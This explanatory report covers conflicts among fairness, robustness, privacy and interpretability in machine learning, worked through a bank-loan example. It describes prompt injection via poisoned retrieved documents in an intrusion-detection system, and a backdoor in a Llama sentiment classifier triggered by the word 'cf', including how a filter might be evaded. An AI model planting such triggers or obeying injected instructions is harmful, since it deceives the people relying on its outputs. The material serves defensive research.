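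Researchers disagree about whether poisoning a model's knowledge base counts as data poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for attacks on training. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes "training or inference data" and attributes it to NIST. But the 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue (Vassilev and colleagues) associates data poisoning with control of the training data. It discusses "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, where the attacker controls a resource that the model reads. The draft European cybersecurity standard counts poisoning of either training data or a knowledge base as data poisoning.

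The share and number of poisoned documents also matter differently here, because the model receives only the few documents that the search returns. Apurba and colleagues studied a system that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past records. An instruction they hid in a retrieved document changed the classification in 35–55% of cases when the system retrieved one document, but in only 0.6–2.4% when it retrieved several. The number of false documents among those retrieved may therefore matter more to an attacker than the size of the database.

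*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* distinguishes data poisoning from hidden instructions in retrieved content, which it describes as "often more pressing" for tools already in use. The distinction also matters when the bank has to repair its chatbot. The bank can remove a false page from the database in minutes, but if the false text was in the training data, it may have to retrain or replace the model.

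## Which properties conflict, and how firmly is that shown?

Improving an AI system in one respect can make it worse in another, even if nobody attacks it. NIST warns that interpretability can conflict with both privacy and accuracy, and that privacy can conflict with accuracy where data are sparse. The evidence for these conflicts varies in strength. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic and affect every possible model. Researchers have proved others only for simplified data and observed still others only in experiments, whose findings might not hold under better training methods.

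### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Several fairness experiments use offender data from COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both were right, and that with these data, a score equally reliable for both groups could not also have equal error rates for both.

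Her formula connects four rates:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

| Symbol | Name | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate | Share of applicants who would default |
| PPV | Precision | Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted |
| FNR | Miss rate | Share of defaulters whom the model approves |
| FPR | False-positive rate | Share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses |

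Suppose the bank offers a riskier kind of loan in two districts, East and West. Half of the applicants from East would default, but only a fifth of those from West. In both districts the model has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. The false-positive rates are then:

East: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%

West: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%

Counting people gives the same result.

| | East | West |
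|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 160 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The model is four times as likely to refuse a creditworthy applicant from East as one from West. The bank could lower East's false-positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but it would then miss 400 of East's 500 defaulters. If it kept the miss rate at 20% instead, precision in East would have to rise to 94%, which would take a much better model. The bank could also raise West's false-positive rate to 20% by refusing another 120 creditworthy people there. That would equalize the error rates, but West's precision would fall to 50% and nobody in East would benefit.

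In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By her formula, if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the tool missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They set three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of applicants with a score of 30% default in East, and the same is true in West. Second, defaulters must have the same average score in both districts. Third, people who repay must also have the same average score in both districts.

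The conflict follows from simple algebra. Let a be the average score of defaulters and b the average score of people who repay. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a district equals its base rate p, so p = pa + (1 − p)b. Rearranging gives b = (1 − a) × p / (1 − p), which is b = 1 − a in East and b = (1 − a)/4 in West. If a and b are the same in both districts, both equations hold only when a = 1 and b = 0, so the model must predict every outcome perfectly.

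The three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of scoring, so it applies to loan officers as much as to software.

Equal approval rates conflict with accuracy for a similar reason. A perfect model would approve 50% of applicants from East and 80% from West. The ratio of these rates is 62.5%, below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. To reach 80% with the fewest mistakes, the bank would have to approve 140 people in East who would default, limiting its accuracy over the 2,000 applicants to at most 93%.

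These are the most firmly established conflicts, and no better algorithm will remove them. They don't determine which measure a bank should give up. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The base rates may also change. If East's default rate fell to West's, perhaps because the bank offered smaller loans there, the conflict would disappear.

### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

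Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. This makes the model harder to evade but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a kind of data for which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

In a banking version of their example, each applicant has one reliable item, such as an employment record, that gives the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues, such as small purchases. Each clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for people who will repay or −0.03 for people who will default. A single clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero about 99.9% of the time.

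An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 turns +0.03 into −0.03, so a model that relies on the clues is almost always wrong. A model that uses only the reliable item is still right 95% of the time, because such a small shift can't reverse that item.

No model can be both 99% accurate on ordinary applicants and robust. The reliable item is wrong for 5% of applicants. A model that errs on only 1% of all applicants can misjudge at most a fifth of that 5%, so when the item and the clues disagree, it must follow the clues at least four times in five. An attack on any of the other 95% produces the same kind of disagreement, but with the clues wrong. The model still follows them at least four times in five, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. For a model that is 96% accurate on ordinary applicants, the limit is 76%.

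The proof is sound but applies only to data like these, in which the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in four image collections overlap too. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. The other collections gave similar results once the researchers set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

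If different classes are always at least 2r apart, a rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust. An image that an attacker has moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. But the rule requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, and a training set contains only some of them.

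Their experiments show how hard this is in practice. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on new images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on new images to 83.5% but raised accuracy under attack to 43.5%. The adversarially trained model classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, so it fit the data but generalized poorly.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how extra training examples can reduce accuracy even if they are all correct. Suppose the right weights for two features are 4 and 0, and the training method chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. With no information about these features, it chooses 0 and 0. An extra example then shows, correctly, that the two weights add up to 4, so the method chooses 2 and 2. This improves the first weight but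 makes the second worse. If the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero, and have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 4² × 1 = 16 to 2² × 1 + 2² × 10 = 44.

More data would correct both weights. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less as the training set grew. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabeled images and a second model then trains adversarially on all the images. They proved that this method removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness for linear regression without noise, but on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, the method only reduced the conflict.

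| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The performance lost to robustness fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

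For loans, the conflict may be harder to avoid than for photographs. Two applicants can fill in identical forms and have different outcomes, so the distance between the classes is zero and Yang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply. Tsipras and colleagues' data resemble credit records in this respect. But few applicants could shift thousands of clues at once, and the bank's logistic regression model uses only a handful of items.

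Robustness still involves a substantial trade-off for image models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary models. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are image collections with 100 and 1,000 classes, respectively.

| Test | Robust models | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
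|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with a limit on the change to each pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The losses are approximate because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for 94 models. When he left those models out, the average losses still ranged from 4 to 14 points.

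Training for more robustness can also lower accuracy while barely improving robustness. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training against a stronger attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under a standard attack from 50.7% to only 50.9%. Knowing only that accuracy and robustness conflict would not tell a developer how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness.

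### Privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Under the usual definition, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers meet this limit by adding random noise, which usually reduces accuracy.

The noise can reduce accuracy more for small groups. Suppose the bank publishes the default rate of each group of borrowers after adding noise to the number of defaults. At ε = 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 defaults, whatever the size of the group. Noise of that size shifts the rate by about 0.03 percentage points in a group of 5,000 but by 7 points in a group of 20.

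Training a model raises a similar problem to publishing a rate. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, also describe noise that disproportionately harms groups with weak signals in the data. They add that checking a model for unfairness often requires records of race, gender or age that privacy rules restrict.

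This conflict is well supported but isn't a law like Chouldechova's formula. Its size depends on ε, the training method and the number of people in the group. If the group of 20 grew to 2,000, the same noise would shift its default rate by only 0.07 points.

### Robustness and privacy

Liwei Song and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because adversarial training widens the gap between a model's accuracy on training images and its accuracy on new ones. An attacker could guess that a CIFAR-10 image was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half the images tested were in the training data, the attacker would be right 53% of the time for the ordinary model and 58% for the adversarially trained one.

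The attacker could do better by altering each image first, as in an evasion attack. The adversarially trained model correctly classifies 93% of altered training images but only 44% of altered new images. An attacker who guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model classifies its altered version correctly would therefore be right 75% of the time. This method fails on the ordinary model, which misclassifies every altered image. These estimates are calculated from published accuracies, not measured in an attack, and they assume the attacker knows the model well enough to compute the alterations.

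Both the privacy loss and the accuracy loss come partly from poor generalization, so one remedy may reduce both. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, dropout raised the adversarially trained model's accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% on ordinary images and from 54.2% to 57.9% under attack. By the same calculation, the attacker's success would fall from 63% to 53%. Dropout would protect privacy less on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's success would fall only from 75% to 72%.

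Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, list many other pairs of properties that studies have found to conflict. For example, fairness methods can make evasion and membership inference attacks easier. Because the list gives only the direction of each effect, a bank can use it to decide what to measure but not to predict how large the loss will be.

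### Explanations, simple models and privacy

Reza Shokri and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of a model's predictions can help an attacker work out whose records were in the training data. This is clearest when the explanation is an example from that data. A bank that tells a rejected applicant "you resemble this earlier borrower, who defaulted" has disclosed a training record. Explanations that score each input leak less directly, but they still give the attacker more information than the decision alone.

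A simple model can instead limit how much it reveals about its training data. Consider a decision tree that contains seven yes-or-no questions, chosen from 64 possible ones, and ends in eight outcomes. The questions take 7 × 6 = 42 bits to specify, the outcomes take 8 bits, and the shape of the tree takes fewer than 9. The whole tree therefore carries less than 60 bits of information, while 10,000 training records with 64 yes-or-no items each contain up to 640,000. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the information a tree can reveal about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of outcomes.

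A small tree can still be unsafe, because a few bits are enough to reveal one person's default if an outcome covers only that person. Even so, NIST's single heading "explainable and interpretable" covers two approaches that can affect privacy differently. Explaining a complicated model reveals extra information, while replacing it with a simple one may reduce the amount that can be revealed.

### Interpretability without a loss of accuracy

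Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. She rejected the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her objection applied especially to data in which each item has a clear meaning, as in the bank's records.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a reason to expect that she is often right. Many tasks have a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, called a Rashomon set. Because the set is large, it may well include a model that is simple, fair or robust, which the developer can choose with almost no loss of accuracy.

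The models in a Rashomon set are almost as accurate as the best one, which Hsu and colleagues describe as typically within 1–3% of the best accuracy. Over 10,000 applications, a loss of three percentage points means 300 more wrong decisions. Some Rashomon sets also contain no model that people can understand. Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for tables of meaningful items and much weaker for photographs or language, where the best models are large neural networks. The evidence therefore shows a conflict between accuracy and interpretability for some kinds of data, but not for all.

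A Rashomon set can also help a bank respond to evasion. If attackers learn to fool its current model, the bank can switch to another in the set that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. Hsu and colleagues showed that two models' accuracies on the attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the manipulated applications, switching can recover at most five percentage points of accuracy. In experiments with small decision trees, those that disagreed most with the attacked tree were generally the most accurate on the attacked inputs.

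The same variety helps an attacker reconstruct the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave a reconstruction attack up to 200 of the trees. The attack made fewer errors when it had more trees, and it did better when the trees disagreed. This conflict comes from disclosing the models, so a bank that kept its spare models private would leak less, but showing them all to an auditor would bring the problem back.

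### Properties that help each other

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In that case, the altered examples act as useful extra data. With larger training sets, the benefit disappeared and accuracy fell below that of ordinary training.

Whether robustness conflicts with ordinary accuracy also depends on the type of alteration. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on rotated and shifted images, choosing the worst of ten versions each time. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Learning to recognize tilted objects probably helps with ordinary photographs too, whereas resisting tiny changes to every pixel may require ignoring useful clues.

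Robust models can also be easier to explain. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected a model's errors. The match between these pixels and the features people would notice was much closer in robust models than in ordinary ones. Training for robustness can therefore reduce a model's accuracy while making its predictions easier to understand.

### Do conflicts come from ignoring causes?

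In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that many conflicts arise because developers ignore how their data came about. In their view, each property requires a model to stay the same when something else changes. A fair model's decisions shouldn't change with a person's sex or age, a private model shouldn't change much when one record is removed, and a robust model should perform equally well in a new place. Training a model for accuracy on past data encourages it to use any predictive pattern, including patterns that violate these requirements.

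A causal graph, which shows what affects what, can help a developer choose which patterns to keep. For example, age may affect a patient's health and type of insurance. A hospital may consider it fair to use the health measurements but not the insurance type. A method that forces predictions to be equal for old and young patients will suppress both.

Binkyte and colleagues tested this on 6,000 artificial patients by predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. They compared five methods, including ordinary training, adding noise for privacy, and a fairness penalty. A model that used the causal graph scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method, which used partial causal knowledge and data from more hospitals, did best on a hospital left out of training.

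The test favours the causal model in several ways, most of which the researchers acknowledge:

- They wrote the rules that generated the data, so the causal graph was certain to be correct.
- They measured explainability by how much a model relied on the approved items. The causal model used nothing else, so its perfect score was automatic.
- They measured both fairness and privacy through insurance type, so ignoring that one item improved both scores.
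- Only the causal model received each patient's hospital directly. This probably helps explain how it was the most accurate even though it ignored age and insurance type, both of which affected the outcome.

The simulation shows that causal knowledge can remove some conflicts in a favourable case, but not how often real conflicts are of this kind. A real hospital would have to work out the causal graph for itself, and a mistake could lead it to discard a legitimate medical signal or keep an unfair one.

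Causal knowledge also can't remove the conflicts that arise from different base rates, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers every way of assigning scores, including one that uses a perfect causal graph. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions will remain. Part of their solution is to replace accuracy on past data with accuracy after a specified change, such as a move to a new hospital. That may be a better goal, but adopting it partly redefines accuracy instead of removing its conflict with fairness.

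### Choosing a model

Suppose the bank has three models for its riskier loans in East and West. Model A, from the earlier example, makes 280 mistakes on 2,000 applicants. The approval ratio is East's approval rate divided by West's. The last two columns show the results of two rules for combining the scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval ratio | Weighted sum (80% accuracy, 20% ratio) | Lower of the two scores |
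|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 62.5% | 81.3 | 62.5 |
| B | 79% | 74% | 78.0 | 74.0 |
| C | 72% | 95% | 76.6 | 72.0 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, because each step from A to C loses accuracy and improves the ratio. All three are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of models that no other available model dominates. If a supplier offered a fourth model with 75% accuracy and a ratio of 70%, the bank could reject it without deciding how much fairness matters, because B is better on both.

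The Pareto front only removes bad options, while a weighted sum chooses among the rest. With the weights used here it selects A, and with equal weights it would select C. No weights select B, because either A or C always has a higher total. A bank that uses only weighted sums will therefore never choose the compromise B, even if its managers prefer it.

A weighted sum also lets one property make up for another, so a small gain in accuracy can outweigh serious unfairness if accuracy has enough weight. NIST's statement that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" suggests judging each model by its lowest score instead. B wins under this rule, with a lowest score of 74.

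But the lowest score depends on how the bank measures each property. Approving everyone would be right for 65% of these applicants, so the bank might reasonably score 65% accuracy as 0 and 100% accuracy as 100. The accuracy scores would then be 60 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, and A would have the highest minimum even though the models hadn't changed. NIST doesn't provide a common scale, so its statement works better as a warning against ignoring a serious weakness than as a formula.

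Sanchez and colleagues propose a third approach. People first choose a fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap between groups, and a privacy limit. The software then finds the most accurate model that meets these requirements. For example, a "strict" fairness setting allows a gap of up to 3 percentage points, and a "lenient" one allows up to 10. The bank would record its choices and the reasons behind them so that they could be audited later.

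This approach selects model C if the minimum approval ratio is 80% and model B if it is 70%. If the bank required both an approval ratio and an accuracy of at least 80%, none of its models would qualify. But the base rates allow up to 93% accuracy at that ratio, so the bank would know that the two requirements are compatible and that it needs a better model.

Minimum requirements come closest to what NIST seems to mean, because a high score on one property can't make up for failure on another. They are also easier to explain to an applicant than a set of weights. But they can exclude a model that barely misses one limit, so the bank should look at the whole Pareto front before it sets the limits.

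NIST says organisations should resolve such trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way. People affected by the bank's decisions may disagree with its choices. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. In three of the four settings, participants preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one. The trade-offs they accepted depended on the setting, and many regarded privacy risks and manipulated results as unfair in themselves. The choices in the survey were simplified (one version represented bias as favouring brunettes), so the answers can't be used to set exact limits for a real system. But they suggest that a bank shouldn't copy its limits from a system that advises on prison sentences.

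## What do defences against poisoning do to the other properties?

Most defences against poisoning reduce the influence of some training records on the model. A bank, for example, rarely knows which of its records are false, so accurate records lose influence too, and those of unusual borrowers often lose the most.

### Removing outliers

Outlier removal deletes training records that differ sharply from the rest, assuming that these will include the false ones. But genuine records can be unusual too. Suppose the attacked district is poorer than the others, with incomes averaging 1.5 standard deviations lower, and incomes in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. A filter that deletes every income more than three standard deviations from the other districts' average would remove about 26 of their 9,600 records (0.27%) and 27 of the attacked district's 400 (6.7%).

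The filter would still pass all 100 false defaults if the attacker gave them incomes typical of the district. Looking for isolated records might not help either, because 100 similar false records would not be isolated, and the search could flag an honest borrower with a rare trade because few other records resemble theirs.

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed research on how defences affect risks they weren't designed for. They report that outlier removal can increase discrimination because the outliers may belong to a minority, and that larger training sets made this worse. They don't give figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

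Removing outliers can also weaken privacy. Outliers are especially exposed to membership inference, but a model retrained without them memorizes other records instead, and the people in those records become more exposed than before.

The loss of accuracy is better documented. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing how defences affect different risks. In one experiment, they removed part of the training data as outliers and retrained the model. The data was not poisoned, so the table shows how much the defence reduces accuracy without an attack.

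| Data | Accuracy with all records | 10% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 84.6% | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Face photographs (LFW) | 81.4% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Pictures of clothing (FMNIST) | 83.5% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 75.4% | 70.5% |

These results are hard to interpret. The method ranks records by their estimated influence on the model's predictions, but in one place the paper describes the deleted records as the least influential, and in another as the most influential. The paper also does not compare the results with deleting the same number of records at random, which would show how much of the loss came from having less data.

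### Voting over separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that works without identifying which records are false. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each record to one of k groups using only the record's contents. The bank trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every application. Adding or deleting a record changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote on each application.

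The margin of the vote therefore gives a guarantee, or certificate, for each decision:

certificate = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank trains 50 models on about 200 records each, and 38 of them approve the baker while 12 refuse. If a tie means refusal, the certificate is (38 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 12.5, which rounds down to 12. Twelve false records could switch at most 12 votes, which would leave a 26–24 majority for approval, but a thirteenth could produce a tie.

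Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different group. The certificate therefore covers 12 added records but only six altered ones. It applies to any attack of that size. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this includes backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

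To withstand 100 false records, the bank would need at least 201 models that all agree. Each model would train on about 50 records, with an average of only two from the attacked district. Levine and Feizi's results show how such small training sets affect accuracy. The last column gives the largest number of added or deleted records for which at least half of the test images had both a correct answer and a certificate.

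| Data | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models gave more protection with a small loss of accuracy on MNIST, an easy task, but reduced both protection and accuracy on the harder tasks. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 93.8% accurate, so voting probably lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on that task, although the two networks had different designs.

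The defence reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the records, without their labels, and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. It would protect the bank from a clerk who falsifies repayment labels, but not from someone who invents borrowers.

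Levine and Feizi report overall accuracy, not accuracy for small groups. With 50 models, each would have about eight records from the district, and many might have none like the baker's. Voting also makes decisions harder to explain. With a single logistic regression model, the bank can show an applicant one set of weights, whereas the vote depends on 50 sets.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each record in several models according to a fixed pattern. The conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is that if accurate prediction requires at least n records, a dataset of N records can tolerate a number of false records roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn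 as efficiently as possible. The bank would then gain more from collecting genuine records than from improving the voting scheme.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds noise that limits the influence of both genuine and false records, so it might protect the model from poisoning as well as protect a borrower's privacy.

The guarantee for several false records follows from the guarantee for one. Let P₀ be the probability that training on the genuine data produces a model that refuses the baker, and Pₖ the probability after an attacker has changed k records. Leaving out the small allowance in the usual definition, each change can multiply the probability by at most e^ε:

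P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₀

P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₀

and, after k steps, Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × P₀

The same bound holds for any other outcome. The table uses ε = 0.1, which gives strong privacy, and assumes a 1% chance that the model would refuse the baker if there were no attack.

| False records | Largest possible factor | Largest possible chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
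| 47 | 110 | No limit below 100% |
| 100 | About 22,000 | No limit below 100% |

The guarantee ensures that ten false records have little effect, but it does not rule out 100 making refusal certain. Reducing ε to 0.01 would bring the factor for 100 records back to 2.7 but would require much more noise.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the attacker's cost function, which measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. If the cost can't be negative, changing k records can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. With ε = 0.1, an attacker must therefore change at least 24 records to cut the expected cost to a tenth.

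Ma and colleagues also attacked differentially private models. One experiment used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1. By changing up to 100 records, the attacker pushed the model towards classifying a small cluster of abnormal patients as normal. In general, the attacks achieved less than the bound allows. Either differential privacy protects models better than the proof shows, or stronger attacks are possible.

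Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, found that private models can do worse under poisoning than undefended ones. They trained logistic regression models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and poisoned the data with five mislabeled copies of a target image. Their vulnerability score is 0 if a model's error on that image equals an undefended model's error without an attack, and 1 if it equals an undefended model's error after one. The median score for private models was 16.5 at ε = 1 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5.

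The noise probably caused much of this damage. The images that were easiest to poison were those that private models most often got wrong. Differential privacy harms small groups in a similar way, since in both cases the noise does the most harm where the model has little relevant data to learn from.

The two papers make different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other. Ma and colleagues compare private models with and without poisoning, while Oprea and Jagielski compare poisoned private models with poisoned ordinary ones. A bank that already needs differential privacy may get some protection from poisoning without giving up anything more, but one that adopts it only as a defence could harm the baker more than the attacker would have.

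Some of the protection may come from gradient clipping, a step in many private training methods that limits how far one record can move the parameters in each update. Clipping without noise does not guarantee privacy, but when Oprea and Jagielski tried it, their best setting reduced vulnerability in 60% of cases and lowered accuracy only from 95.7% to 94.7%.

Waheed and colleagues tested private training on a much larger model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker's trigger was the meaningless word "cf". They also tested ONION, a filter that uses another language model to detect and delete out-of-place words. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer and, in the last row, the accuracy on ordinary reviews.

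| Poisoned reviews (of 67,349) | No defence | Private training, ε = 1 | Private training, ε = 8 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 67 | 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 673 | 100% | 50% | 55% | 8% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 8% |
| Accuracy | About 96% | 88–90% | 94% | 93–94% |

With 67 poisoned reviews and ε = 1, the theoretical factor is e^67, which is too large for the proof to provide a useful guarantee, but private training still almost eliminated the backdoor. With 3,367 poisoned reviews, private training made practically no difference. Testing only one of these amounts would have made private training look either excellent or useless.

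ONION worked equally well at every size, probably because "cf" is so obviously out of place. An attacker who chose an ordinary phrase might get past it. The filter could also delete unfamiliar names or dialect words from honest reviews, much as outlier removal deletes unusual borrowers, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### Hidden updates in federated learning

If ten banks use federated learning, the updates they send to the server can still reveal something about their records. The banks might use cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates, but this also hides a poisoned update.

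Suppose the model has one parameter, nine honest banks send +1, and a dishonest bank sends −19. A server that receives the ten numbers separately can use their median, +1, which the dishonest number doesn't affect. But if the server receives only the total, −10, it can't distinguish this case from one in which all ten banks sent −1.

The banks could instead add random noise to their own updates before sending them. The server can then compare individual updates, but the noise makes the honest ones differ more, so a poisoned one stands out less. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the unavoidable cost. They assume that the server follows the agreed procedure but may try to learn about the participants' records. Without constants and logarithmic terms, the error of any method that is both private and robust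 is at least:

d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

| Symbol | Meaning | In the banks' case |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of participants | 10 |
| f | Number that may be dishonest | 1 |
| m | Records held by each participant | 1,000 |
| d | Number of parameters in the model | 20 |
| ε | Privacy limit, where smaller is stricter | Chosen by the banks |
| G | How much honest participants' data differ | Larger if the banks serve different kinds of customer |

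The first term is the accuracy lost to privacy alone, the third is the accuracy lost to robustness alone, and the middle term is the extra loss from having both. The trilemma is that, with a server like this, the banks can't have strong privacy, strong robustness and full accuracy together.

Dividing the middle term by the first gives f/d, which is 1/20 here, so the extra error is small compared with the error from privacy alone. Both terms shrink as each bank contributes more records, but the third doesn't, because it comes from real differences between the banks. An honest bank with unusual customers can send an update that looks like an attack. This is the same problem as in outlier removal, with whole banks in place of individual borrowers.

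Allouah and colleagues designed a method that nearly matches this limit for a class of well-behaved training problems. The server considers every group of n − f updates and averages the group whose updates differ least from one another. There are ten groups to check if one bank in ten is dishonest, but about 17 trillion if ten in 100 are, so the method is impractical at that scale.

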